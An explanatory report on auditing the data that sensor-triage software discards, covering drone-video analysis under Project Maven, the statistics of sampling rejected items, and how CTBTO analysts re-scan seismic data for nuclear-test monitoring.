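# Auditing what sensor-triage algorithms discard

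## What triage software rejects, and four ways to check it

In sensor triage, software sorts sensor data before any person looks at it. Armies, intelligence agencies and border services record more video, radar, seismic and radio data than their staff can examine, so a triage algorithm decides which data to pass to a human analyst and which to set aside or delete. Most of the rejected data shows empty road, weather and ordinary traffic, but a small part may contain what the sensor was meant to detect. Nobody normally reviews the rejected data, so the size of that part is unknown, and an audit is an attempt to estimate it.

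There have long been too few analysts to review all the data that sensors collect. Allen (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a team working around the clock could analyse only a fraction of the data from a single drone, and that most of the rest went unwatched. The article appeared in the same month that Project Maven, the US Defense Department's programme for applying image recognition to drone video, reached its first users.

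### One hour of drone video

At 30 frames a second, one hour of video from a Reaper, a remotely piloted US Air Force aircraft, contains 108,000 frames, or 120 clips of 30 seconds each. Public documents describe most of the video's route from the camera to the analyst, but they date from different years, and none covers the whole route for a system now in service.

The first loss occurs at the camera, which records only what is in its view. RAND's 2012 study *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation*, by Menthe, Cordova and colleagues, likens the standard camera's view, which covers tens or hundreds of square metres, to a soda straw. No later check can recover what lay outside it. Wide-area cameras do record the surroundings, but their output is also limited. ARGUS, a 1.8-gigapixel sensor then in development, could cover more than 100 square kilometres, and the study expected it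 to supply perhaps 65 "chip-outs", cut-out videos each about as wide as one ordinary drone view. On those figures, the chip-outs together show less than a thousandth of the ground in front of the camera, and the person or software that chooses them rejects the rest.

The video then travels by satellite link to ground stations, where crews watch it. RAND counted 30 video analysts for every patrol that keeps one aircraft overhead day and night, allowing for shifts and leave. Staffing on that scale could not keep up with the growth in cameras. A year later, *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (Cordova, Millard and colleagues, 2013) recommended software that would steer analysts towards the significant frames.

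Such software commonly scores each item by how likely it is to be of interest, then compares the score with a threshold (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*). Lowering the threshold makes the software flag passing birds, but raising it may make it miss a real intruder. If six of the hour's 120 clips score above the threshold, the software rejects the other 114, including any clip in which a truck under trees scored just below it.

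A flagged clip can still go unseen if analysts don't have time to review it. Ish and colleagues imagine an analyst who receives 10,000 images a day, of which ten are useful, and has time to review 100. Choosing at random, the analyst finds one useful image every ten days. With software that catches 62% of the useful images and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the analyst finds three a day. But that software flags about 206 images a day, so more than half of them stay unopened, and an auditor should count those as rejected too. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best threshold makes the software flag exactly as many items as the analyst can review. Whether a clip is seen therefore depends on staffing as well as on its content. If half the analysts leave, the threshold should rise, and some clips that would previously have reached a person no longer will.

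Deletion comes last. The National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* (2015) sets the rule for one Marine Corps system, a mobile terminal on which small units receive drone video. The system deletes the video once someone has analysed it and reported on it. The rule covers only this type of terminal, and a copy may survive elsewhere in the network. If none does, nobody can check later whether the analysis missed anything.

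### Four cells and the measures they give

Each clip either holds a target or does not, and the triage algorithm either passes it or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives invented figures for a day when the software sorts 1,010,000 clips and passes 10,000.

| | Holds a target | Holds no target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to an analyst | 30 (hits) | 9,970 (false alarms) | 10,000 |
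| Rejected | 20 (misses) | 999,980 (correct rejections) | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 50 | 1,009,950 | 1,010,000 |

A miss, or false negative, is an item of interest that the algorithm rejected. A false alarm, or false positive, is an item of no interest that it passed to a human. Prevalence is the share of all incoming data that is of interest, here 50 in 1,010,000, or about 0.005%. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of all items of interest that the algorithm passed on, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The elusion rate is the share of rejected items that are of interest, here 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. The term comes from electronic discovery, the search of large document collections for evidence in lawsuits, and Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) note in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that it has seen little use outside the law. Precision is the share of passed items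 (the top row) that are of interest, here 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%.

Accuracy, the share of all items that the software sorts correctly, is close to useless here, although it is the measure most people use. The software in the table has an accuracy of 99%, but a program that rejected every clip would reach 99.995%. In a less extreme case from Ish and colleagues, a second system for the same analyst has 99% accuracy, compared with 98% for the first, but finds only one useful image a day, compared with three.

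A false alarm takes half a minute of the analyst's time, but nobody can know in advance how much harm a miss will do, since that depends on what was in the clip and what a commander would have done about it. Ish and colleagues count how many misses remain for a given amount of analyst time, rather than putting both errors on one scale. That seems right, but it requires a way to count the misses.

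### Why ordinary work hides the misses

An analyst who opens a false alarm sees within seconds that the road is empty, so counts of false alarms, and complaints about them, build up during normal shifts without a separate study. Missed clips never reach a screen, so a miss is discovered only by some other route, such as a bomb going off or another sensor catching the same truck. An organisation that estimates recall from the items it has checked is therefore using the top row of the table and only one or two entries from the bottom row. If one of the 20 misses is discovered, the organisation will record 30 hits and one miss, and will estimate recall at 97% when it is actually 60%. This error in estimated recall is called verification bias, and it arises when people check mainly the items that the algorithm flagged.

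Medical statisticians know the problem well, because doctors seldom order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks normal. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) describe a hypothetical screening of 500 patients. The scan flags 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among biopsied patients alone, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. Scaling the biopsy results up to each group's full size gives an estimated 67 cancers among the 100 flagged patients and 50 among the other 400, which lowers recall to 67 of 117, or 57%.

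The correction is simple, but a few cases can change its result a lot. If the 40 biopsies of normal scans had found four cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would have been 63%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which one person in ten had the definitive test. Their estimates of the scan's overall quality varied about as much as estimates from a study of 100 people who all had the test. People who run sensor networks have rarely checked anywhere near a tenth of what their software rejected.

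### The four checks

In a random audit, people review a random sample of the rejected clips to estimate how much of the rejected pile is of interest. Because the sample is random, the auditor doesn't need a theory about what kind of target the software overlooks.

Raw retention means keeping the unfiltered sensor record for a set period so that someone can search it again when a new question arises. Someone still has to do that search to find anything. Allen describes how analysts in Iraq could rewind the video after a roadside bomb to see who had planted it and where that person had come from.

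In re-screening, new software or new reviewers examine stored data that the algorithm rejected. A better or better-informed second screening can find what the first one missed, but it can't reveal what both miss.

A planted target is a real or simulated item of known identity that testers put into the live data to see whether the system finds it. Because the testers know how many they planted, they can calculate recall directly from the share the system finds, at least for targets of that kind. They need another method to check how closely unplanted targets resemble the planted ones.

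### The arithmetic of a random audit

The random audit has the simplest mathematics of the four checks, but the numbers are discouraging when targets are rare. In the bottom row of the table, 20 of the 1,000,000 rejected clips hold a target. About 350 cameras filming continuously produce a million clips in a day. How many clips must an auditor draw to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one target?

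If the auditor draws a fraction *f* of the pile, the probability of missing any one target clip is 1 − *f*, and the probability of missing all 20 is about (1 − *f*)²⁰. Setting the latter to 0.05 gives *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 0.139, so the auditor must draw about 139,000 clips. At 30 seconds a clip, viewing one day's rejections would take about 1,160 hours, or 145 eight-hour shifts. On average, the sample would contain just under three of the 20 targets.

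Even this assumes that the reviewer recognises every target. A reviewer who recognises four in five needs about 174,000 clips and 1,450 hours. Reviewers who know that every clip was rejected are also more likely to miss targets, because they expect to see nothing. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that when reviewers know or can guess how an item was first classified, no one can put a limit on the resulting error. The obvious precaution is to mix rejected and passed clips without labelling them.

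A team that views 10,000 clips a day, which takes about 83 person-hours, has an 18% chance of finding at least one target on any given day and a 95% chance over 15 days, if the software and the traffic stay the same. Spreading the audit over many days is a workable way to learn that the software misses targets, but a poor way to catch the ones it missed, since a truck in the first day's clip will have moved on long before the fifteenth day.

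If a sample of *n* items contains no targets, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the elusion rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If the elusion rate is *p*, the probability of finding no targets in *n* draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same rule to bound the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered.

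If an auditor watches 3,000 clips, which takes 25 hours, and finds no target, the rule puts the elusion rate below one in 1,000. In a pile of a million clips, that still allows up to 1,000 missed targets, on a day when the software passed 30. Recall could therefore lie anywhere between 3% and 100%. To bring the bound down to the true rate of 0.002%, the auditor would need 150,000 draws with no target. This is slightly more than the 139,000 above because the rule treats the pile as infinite.

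Sample sizes that seem adequate elsewhere are far too small here. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in electronic discovery on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion with 95% confidence and a margin of two percentage points. In the drone pile, two percentage points is 20,000 clips. A sample of 2,399 has less than a one in 20 chance of including any of the 20 targets, so on most days the auditor would find nothing and might well feel reassured. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* says that samples of this size may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

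Even an exact elusion rate does not show how good the software is, because it is the share of rejected clips that contain targets, while recall is the share of targets that the software passed. With the same 20 misses and the same elusion rate of 0.002%, software that passed 380 targets would have a recall of 95%, and software that passed five would have a recall of 20%. The elusion rate is meaningful only when compared with prevalence, which is the elusion rate that picking clips at random would leave. The prevalence in the table is 0.005%, so the software has made the rejected pile only about two and a half times poorer in targets than the raw stream.

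Human reviewers also miss targets that the software passes to them. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, a professional body for electronic-discovery specialists, describes a comparison that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. A sample of the documents that the software had rejected contained nothing relevant, so the tool's reported recall was 100%. An expert then reviewed a random sample of the entire collection, without knowing how the workflow had classified each document, and recall was 64%. Much of the gap arose because contract reviewers had marked relevant documents as irrelevant after the software passed them on. A drone analyst can likewise overlook a truck in a passed clip, and an auditor will find that error only by sampling the passed clips as well as the rejected ones.

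## Project Maven and drone video: the public record on missed targets

Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, began in April 2017 and is hard to study from outside. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that its budget is classified and that it has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. The public knows about its performance mostly from officials' speeches and from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. Both give many figures, but nearly all of them concern what the software found, how often those detections were wrong, or how fast it worked.

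### From video frame to box on a screen

In the first field trials, the software ran on the ground computers that received the drone's video, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). It drew a box around each object it recognised, labelled it as a person, a vehicle or a type of building, and tracked it across the screen. A Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then calculated the object's coordinates and placed it on a map, which analysts had been doing by hand.

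The early models judged each video frame separately, so they could recognise an object in one frame and miss it in the next, which made the boxes around objects flicker. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team sent some of its first algorithms to Somalia, where analysts found the flickering distracting. The software also boxed nearly everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

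Maven discarded nothing at this stage. It drew boxes on top of the full picture, so a man the software missed was still on the screen, where an analyst could find him. People were not reliable either. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson gives the example of five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot.

The software becomes a filter once analysts start from its detections instead of from the image. That shift is under way at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government and took over Maven's image recognition around the start of 2023. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told reporters in 2024 that NGA was training models to find anomalies "while we're not looking at a particular image" (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to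 standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024). Whitworth said in 2025 that the models were producing millions of detections a day and that NGA was using AI to help sift those too (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). An object can therefore be missed either because no model detects it or because the sifting ranks its detection too low.

It is unclear how far analysts have stopped watching the full feed. In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), Pierson, a former head of analysis at NGA, writes that Maven moved analysts from exhaustive scanning to a supervisory role, but that US intelligence and defence organisations as a whole still rely mainly on people scanning imagery by hand. The paper gives no figure for the share of video that someone watches from start to finish.

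Where people work from the algorithm's detections, they can review them very quickly. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Even a slower reviewer who saw only the detections could catch only false alarms, not targets the algorithm had missed.

### Performance figures from 2017 to 2026

Several of the figures in the table come from Manson's reporting, through The Economist's review *Point, click, destroy* (2026), Kraus, and a Nordot article that repeats numbers from Bloomberg. The rest come from officials, one of them through Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*.

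| Date | Figure | What it measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | About 60% after a few days, about 80% after just over a week | Objects identified correctly in video from ScanEagle, a small drone | Government Executive |
| From late 2017 | More than half wrong | Detections in the early deployment in Somalia | Kraus |
| Not stated | 70% in Afghanistan, 30% in the Philippines | "Success rates" of models moved from one country to the other | *Point, click, destroy* |
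| 2022 | Up to 267 in one day | Possible targets passed to Ukraine with Maven's help | Kraus |
| 2024 | About 60%, falling to 30% in snow; soldiers 84% | Tanks identified correctly | Nordot |
| "Long after" Maven's deployment in Ukraine | Ten per square kilometre | Incorrect detections | *Point, click, destroy* |
| May 2025 | 80% improvement in a year | Time the models take to produce detections | Whitworth |
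| Not stated | 40% more in a year | Imagery that analysts sorted through | Defense Daily |
| 2026 | Five times faster, allowing 5,000 targets a day | Targeting with the help of large language models | *Point, click, destroy* |

Only the tank figures come close to a miss rate. If the testers started from images known to contain a tank, then 60% is recall, meaning the software missed 40 of every 100 tanks, and 70 of every 100 in snow, while soldiers missed 16. Even then, the figures come from a prepared test with the models of the time, not from sampling what Maven had passed over in use.

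The percentages from 2017 are harder to interpret, because "correct 80% of the time" could refer to the software's detections or to all the objects in the video. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software boxes 50 of them and labels 40 correctly. It is right about 80% of its boxes but has correctly identified only 40% of the vehicles. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven, was describing an early success to reporters, and the published account of the trial does not give the denominator.

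It is also unclear whether the trial team counted frames or objects, and the miss rate depends on which they counted. If frames were independent, software that recognises a man in 30% of the frames he appears in would miss him in all 30 frames of one second only about once in 44,000 times (0.7³⁰). But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a branch that hides him in one frame will usually hide him in the next. Software can therefore score badly by frames while missing hardly anyone, or score well while missing the few people who are trying to stay hidden, who are likely to be the ones an analyst most wants to see.

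Performance also depends heavily on location. The models that fell from 70% to 30% had been trained on images of people on dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines people walked in front of thick green jungle. In Ukraine the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Shanahan described a milder case of this problem in 2017, when the trial area had more scrub, fewer buildings and some unfamiliar animals, and the team updated the algorithm six times in about eight days. An auditor who pooled samples over 15 days, as in the previous section's example, would have mixed results from at least seven versions of the software.

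The number of false alarms indirectly affects how many targets are missed. At ten false alarms per square kilometre, an image covering 500 square kilometres produces 5,000, and an analyst who spends five seconds on each needs about seven hours to dismiss them. A higher detection threshold would shorten that work but miss more targets, so an improvement in the false-alarm figure, reported alone, could come from either a better model or a stricter threshold.

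The speed figures do not measure missed targets. Whitworth told the 2025 symposium that the best way to judge a year's progress was to measure "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models turn images into detections. A model can get faster without finding more targets. A record of 267 possible targets in a day also does not show how many more were in the same imagery.

Manson's book describes two incidents in which the software did better than people. During a live US raid, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. In the other, American forces were about to launch a strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second.

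The replay is the better evidence because the team knew the shepherd was there and could have seen the software miss him, but it is only one clip. The man in the bushes became a story because a box appeared around him. People seldom tell stories about misses, so anecdotes like this one will tend to favour the software, however good it is.

NGA's undated web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy that will "meet or exceed human detection" among Maven's key objectives, but gives no number. On the Bloomberg figures, meeting that objective would have meant finding at least 84 of every 100 tanks. Up to 16 would still go unseen unless a person checked the imagery the algorithm had not flagged.

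### Should the machine look first?

Pierson proposes having machines scan imagery first by default, with analysts scanning by hand only where they can justify it, and presents this as a reversal of current practice. Pierson argues that no workforce can keep pace with the imagery and that US institutions have been slow to use technology that already works.

A rough test of the idea using the tank figures assumes that the software's 60% and the soldiers' 84% are both recall, and that the two make their mistakes independently. In 100 images with one tank each, soldiers who see only what the software passes would receive 60 tanks and recognise about 50, so about 50 would be missed. If the soldiers and the software each searched all 100 images, together they would miss about six. Filtering with software first is therefore much worse if there are enough people to look at every image.

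There usually aren't enough analysts to open every image. If they can open only a tenth of the images and choose them at random, they find about eight tanks, compared with 50 if software screens the images first. Analysts who open a share *s* of the images find 84 × *s* tanks, and those who open only the images the software flags find 84 × 0.6. Screening with software first therefore finds more tanks whenever analysts could otherwise open less than 60% of the images. In general, that threshold equals the software's recall, so in snow it would fall to 30%.

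The independence assumption overstates how much the joint search would find, since a tank under a net is hard for both analysts and software to spot. Better models would also move the threshold in Pierson's favour. Even so, the calculation shows why an agency needs to know its software's recall before it makes this change, because recall is harder to measure afterwards. While analysts still watch the full picture, they notice some of the software's misses in their normal work. Government Executive describes analysts correcting the algorithm when it mislabelled an object, and the same analysts could have recorded the objects it failed to box. Once analysts see only detections, someone has to deliberately sample the rest of the footage to find the misses.

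### Inspectors and accreditation

The inspectors general of the Pentagon and of NGA completed the most substantial official review of Maven so far, a joint evaluation, on 10 February 2026. The full report is secret, but the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) includes an unclassified summary. The inspectors credit NGA with "significant progress" in bringing Maven into its own operations and into military use. They also found that NGA had no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's current and future capabilities, though they described this as outside the scope of their work. They recommended a written process with milestones, a plan for sustaining the system, and a procedure for handling user requests.

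The summary contains nothing about accuracy or missed targets. That is weak evidence about the secret part, because the inspectors had set out to assess how effectively NGA had integrated and fielded Maven, and an evaluation of that kind can be thorough without measuring recall. Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2026), the Pentagon inspector general's public listing, shows a single recommendation, still open in May. (The Defense Department has used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

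On 29 June the Pentagon's inspector general opened a follow-up evaluation, announced in a two-page memorandum, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (Department of War OIG, 2026). Its stated aim is to find out whether officials have acted on open recommendations from five earlier evaluations, including one of Maven. Unless the inspectors widen its scope, the follow-up need not test what Maven misses.

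NGA has also launched a pilot to accredit imagery models, called the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models (NGA, 2024). Assessors look at how the developer built and tested a model and how robust the method is. By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one for its own use in Maven and one from another intelligence agency, and had set criteria for a "model card", a standard document describing each model. In 2026 it invited companies to put models through a 90-day process (ISS Tracker, *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, 2026), in a campaign due to run until 21 July (SpaceWatch.Global, *GEOINT 2026*, 2026).

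This kind of accreditation could include recall on a test set, and a competent assessor would presumably ask for it, but the public descriptions are not that detailed. They also cover a model only before or apart from its daily use, and none mentions a duty to sample what an accredited model passes over once it is in service. A model moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines could therefore keep its accreditation while losing more than half its success rate.

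Whitworth's explanation of the pilot dealt with the risk of hitting the wrong target rather than failing to detect one. He told reporters in 2024 that the issue was positive identification, and whether the United States might have to make "some sort of an apology" after getting something wrong. When an analyst never sees a launcher because the software missed it, there may be nobody to apologise to, and perhaps nobody who knows the error occurred.

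The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons has a similar gap. Manson told Hendrix that it calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. That standard applies to decisions to fire, so it doesn't cover a target that never appeared on anyone's screen. A missed civilian can still affect a decision to fire, because the person making it may not know the civilian is there.

Pierson, a member of the profession, finds limited doctrine for confidence scores, uncertainty or auditability in operations. Pierson recommends shared infrastructure for continuous retraining and validation, with emphasis on edge cases and negative examples (images that do not contain the target), and recommends making performance monitoring part of the authorisation to use a model. An agency that did this could readily add a random audit of rejected imagery, but Pierson does not specify one, and these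 too are recommendations.

The Pentagon's reason for starting with drone video may help explain why counting misses had low priority. Allen recounts that outside experts advised the Pentagon to find a narrow, data-rich problem where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Counting cars for a spreadsheet fits that description. By 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was testing how Maven could help directly with targeting.

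### What happens to the video afterwards

An audit or a re-screening needs the original video, and the public record on how long the US military keeps it is incomplete. The Marine Corps disposal rule described in the previous section lets a terminal delete drone video once an analyst has reported on it. Crews of the Navy's P-8, a submarine-hunting aircraft, went further and wiped their hard drives at the end of every mission. Maven staff discovered this when they wanted to train an algorithm to find submarines, and they got P-8 data after some resistance from the Navy.

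That episode suggests that demand for training data may do more to preserve sensor records than concern about misses does. Other archives already existed in 2017, when the Maven team trained its first algorithms on thousands of hours of stored battlefield video from the Middle East. According to Allen, people labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets. But a training archive is a poor substitute for an archive of rejected footage, because developers choose much of it to show the objects they care about, while an auditor needs the clips in which the software found nothing.

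Storage capacity is probably less of an obstacle than it once was. In May 2025, Whitworth said NGA held more than 290 petabytes in Amazon's commercial cloud. Allen wrote that one drone produces many terabytes a day. Assuming five terabytes a day, 290 petabytes would hold the output of 100 drones for about 19 months. NGA's holdings include much besides drone video, so this calculation shows only the scale. A wide-area camera, which films a whole town at once, would fill the same space much sooner.

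Rules on civilian harm give commanders another reason to keep footage. A Pentagon instruction of December 2023, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*, directed commands to assess reports that their operations had hurt civilians, and stored video is an obvious source for such assessments. But the process starts with a report of harm, and nobody files one when the software detected nothing and no one fired. The instruction therefore does little to protect footage that the software rejected.

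Ukraine has gone much further in keeping what its drones film. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 front-line drone crews, had stored two million hours of footage since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters that the system began as a way for commanders to see all nearby drone feeds on one screen. The team later started saving the video as a record of the war, and then found that it could also be used to train AI.

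Keeping raw video on this scale would permit the checks that the US record lacks. Two million hours is 240 million clips of 30 seconds. If a detection model rejected nearly all of them, the 3,000-clip audit from the previous section would still take only 25 hours, but finding no target would not rule out almost 240,000 misses. Dmitriev described using the video for command, history and training, so an audit of this sort would be a new use.

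### The Kabul footage

The best-known case in which a review of stored drone video changed the original assessment is a US strike in Kabul that did not involve Maven. On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone fired a missile at a white Toyota and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US forces had followed the car for about eight hours, believing that the driver, who worked for an American aid organisation, was preparing an attack for the Islamic State.

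Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. The stored video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. The team that ordered the strike had watched the video live and concluded no children were there. Said told reporters that the child was far from obvious and that a viewer had to be looking to notice. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, along with confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war.

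People, not an algorithm, had missed the child. Kraus confirms that Maven did not assist in the strike, so the case is not evidence for or against triage software. (The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has not been shown to be a filtering failure either; Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had yet to release its findings.) The Kabul case does illustrate how much a second look depends on what the reviewer already knows. Said's team knew that children had died, and where and when, while an analyst sampling rejected clips has none of this information. The fair way to estimate how many live viewers would have seen the child is to show the clip, among many others, to people who don't know what happened.

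One member of the Maven team drew a stronger conclusion in a LinkedIn post that Kraus quotes. He asserted that the ten civilians would have lived if the effort to put AI on military drone feeds had not been delayed, and he blamed Google's resistance for the delay. After employees protested, Google had decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract. His claim could be tested, at least in part, by running the 2021 software on the stored video, as the team did with the shepherd. A box around a small figure two minutes before launch might well have made someone hesitate. But the strike team's larger mistake was about who the driver was and what he was doing, and a detector that correctly labelled him as a person would not have corrected that mistake.

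## Nuclear-test monitoring: analysts re-scan what the software passed over

The International Data Centre in Vienna, part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), watches for nuclear tests. Its analysts routinely search data that their software has passed over, and they publish counts of what they find. No public document shows anyone doing this for Maven.

The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and bans nuclear explosions of any size. It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not, but the organisation already runs most of the monitoring network. As of February 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified (CTBTO, 2026). They record ground motion, underwater sound, infrasound (sound too low for people to hear) and radioactive material in the air. Ground motion is the main evidence for underground tests. It is also hard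 to triage, because the same instruments record earthquakes and quarry blasts all day, and years may pass without a test.

### From ground motion to a bulletin

Primary seismic stations send the data centre a continuous recording, while auxiliary stations normally send only the segments that the centre's software requests. Many stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over a few hundred metres to more than 40 kilometres. Software corrects for the delays between the sensors' signals and adds them, which strengthens a real wave relative to the noise. The gain is at most the square root of the number of sensors, so a 16-sensor array could in theory detect waves a quarter as strong as those a single sensor could detect. Kitov (2026) notes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the gain is smaller in practice.

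The detector compares two running averages of the recording's amplitude, one over a short window and one over a long window. A passing wave raises the short-term average first, so the ratio of the two rises, and the software logs a detection when it crosses a threshold. With a threshold of 3, a wave that lifts the short-term average to 40 units triggers a detection if the long-term average is 10, but not if a storm has raised it to 20. Kitov points out that this method doesn't use the shape of the wave, so it works for any kind of signal but loses information that could separate a weak signal from noise.

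For each detection, the software estimates when the wave arrived, which direction it came from, and how fast it crossed the array. It also assigns a phase, meaning the type of wave and the route it took through the Earth. A program called Global Association, which the centre has run since 2001 with only minor changes, then looks for detections at different stations that a single event could have caused. It divides the Earth's surface into cells and checks which detections fit the known travel times from each cell.

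The program produces three successive lists of events, one, four and six hours after the data arrive. It uses events on the first two to request recordings from auxiliary stations. The third list, SEL3 (Standard Event List 3), goes to the analysts, so it is the output of the triage algorithm. The algorithm rejects everything else, including detections that the program could not assign to an event and all recordings in which the detector logged nothing.

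Analysts then review SEL3 event by event. They delete false events, correct arrival times, separate events the software merged, and add events it missed. About 43% of SEL3 events are false, according to Tibi, Encarnacao and colleagues in *The Iterative Processing Framework*. The figure was above 58% in the data that Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) used for *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*. One cause, they write, is that the association program uses only the stations that detected something, while a human expert also considers which stations should have recorded the event but did not.

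The results go into two lists. The analysts' list (the Late Event Bulletin) includes events recorded by at least three seismic, two infrasound or two underwater stations. The final bulletin (the Reviewed Event Bulletin) goes to the treaty's member states and has stricter rules, including a minimum of three primary stations. Ali and Alamneh report in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre* that from 2000 to 2024 the analysts' list accumulated 1,019,870 events and the final bulletin 815,005. About one in five events that the analysts accept as real therefore never reaches the final bulletin.

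The workload is small compared with that of drone video. In 2013 SEL3 contained 54,327 events, or about 149 a day. A single drone camera records 149 half-minute clips in about an hour and a quarter. The small workload probably explains why the centre can have people check every item the software passes to them and still search for more.

### How analysts look for missed events

Ali and Alamneh list three kinds of tool. The first shows when waves from a possible event should have reached each station, so analysts can look for matching signals. The second lets analysts examine raw waveforms and unassigned detections by eye, which they do especially after large earthquakes and in regions of interest. The third is a button that brings up extra candidate events from a program called NET-VISA.

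Analysts search where a station is especially sensitive, or where an unassigned detection looks too strong to be noise, rather than sampling at random. As of 2020, they did not systematically search the remaining data by hand after finishing with SEL3 and the automatic suggestions. The events they add therefore give a minimum for the number the software missed, but not an elusion rate, because nobody knows what the unsearched recordings contain.

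NET-VISA grew out of a 2009 workshop on machine learning. For each group of detections, it compares the probability that one event caused them with the probability that they are unrelated noise and echoes, and scores the event by the ratio of the two. The calculation includes the chance that each station would record an event of that size at that distance, so a station that detected nothing counts against the event, much as it does for a human expert. The program updates most of its probabilities every week using the previous 60 days of the analysts' list.

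When the centre chose that 60-day period, it treated a missed event as ten times as bad as a false one. Nearly all misses here are small earthquakes, so a fixed ratio is easier to defend than it would be for intelligence images. However, the centre did not set the ratio with a missed nuclear test in mind.

The program also uses a map of past earthquakes, which raised concern that it might discard a test in a region with few earthquakes. The centre checked this using North Korea's third test, in 2013. The location lowered the event's score by 12.7, but the detections were so strong that it still scored 821.5.

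Before adopting NET-VISA, the centre had two analysts apply it to three days of data that colleagues had already reviewed and searched, which made the test a re-screening in the strict sense. The software produced 116 candidate events that were not on their colleagues' list. The two analysts accepted 42 as real, including six good enough for the final bulletin, an average of two a day. Both the old software and the earlier analysts had missed these six.

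All analysts have used the button since January 2018. Between July 2018 and July 2019, SEL3 contained about 70% of the events in the final bulletin, and NET-VISA's own list contained about 86%. NET-VISA therefore missed about 14% of events, less than half of the 30% that SEL3 missed. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) reports a similar 60% reduction from earlier work. The operational comparison somewhat overstates NET-VISA's advantage, because analysts had built part of the final bulletin from its suggestions. A fairer test used events from 2013 whose locations an independent seismological centre had confirmed to within five kilometres. NET-VISA found more of these events than either SEL3 or the human analysts.

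### How much the software misses

Estimates of the share of events that SEL3 lacks range from 10% to 40%, largely because people have counted different things. Tibi and colleagues found that the share of events on the analysts' list that they had added by hand rose from about 10% in 2001 to about 30% in 2017. *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the abstract for a conference talk, puts the share at about 20%. The slides for that talk, *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Wang, Bittner and colleagues, 2023), give two higher figures.

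| Period | Share | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About 10% | Events on the analysts' list that analysts added | Tibi and colleagues |
| 2017 | About 30% | The same | Tibi and colleagues |
| Reported in 2023 | About 20% | Events on the analysts' list whose ID number is not in SEL3 | Rambolamanana and colleagues |
| 2010–2022 | 27% | The same | Wang and colleagues |
| 2010–2022 | 36% | Events on the analysts' list that match no SEL3 event | Wang and colleagues |
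| Reported in 2025 | 17–21% | Events that analysts added by scanning; about 17% of the final bulletin | Ali and Alamneh |
| Reported in 2026 | About 40% | Events in the final bulletin that did not start from SEL3 | Kitov |

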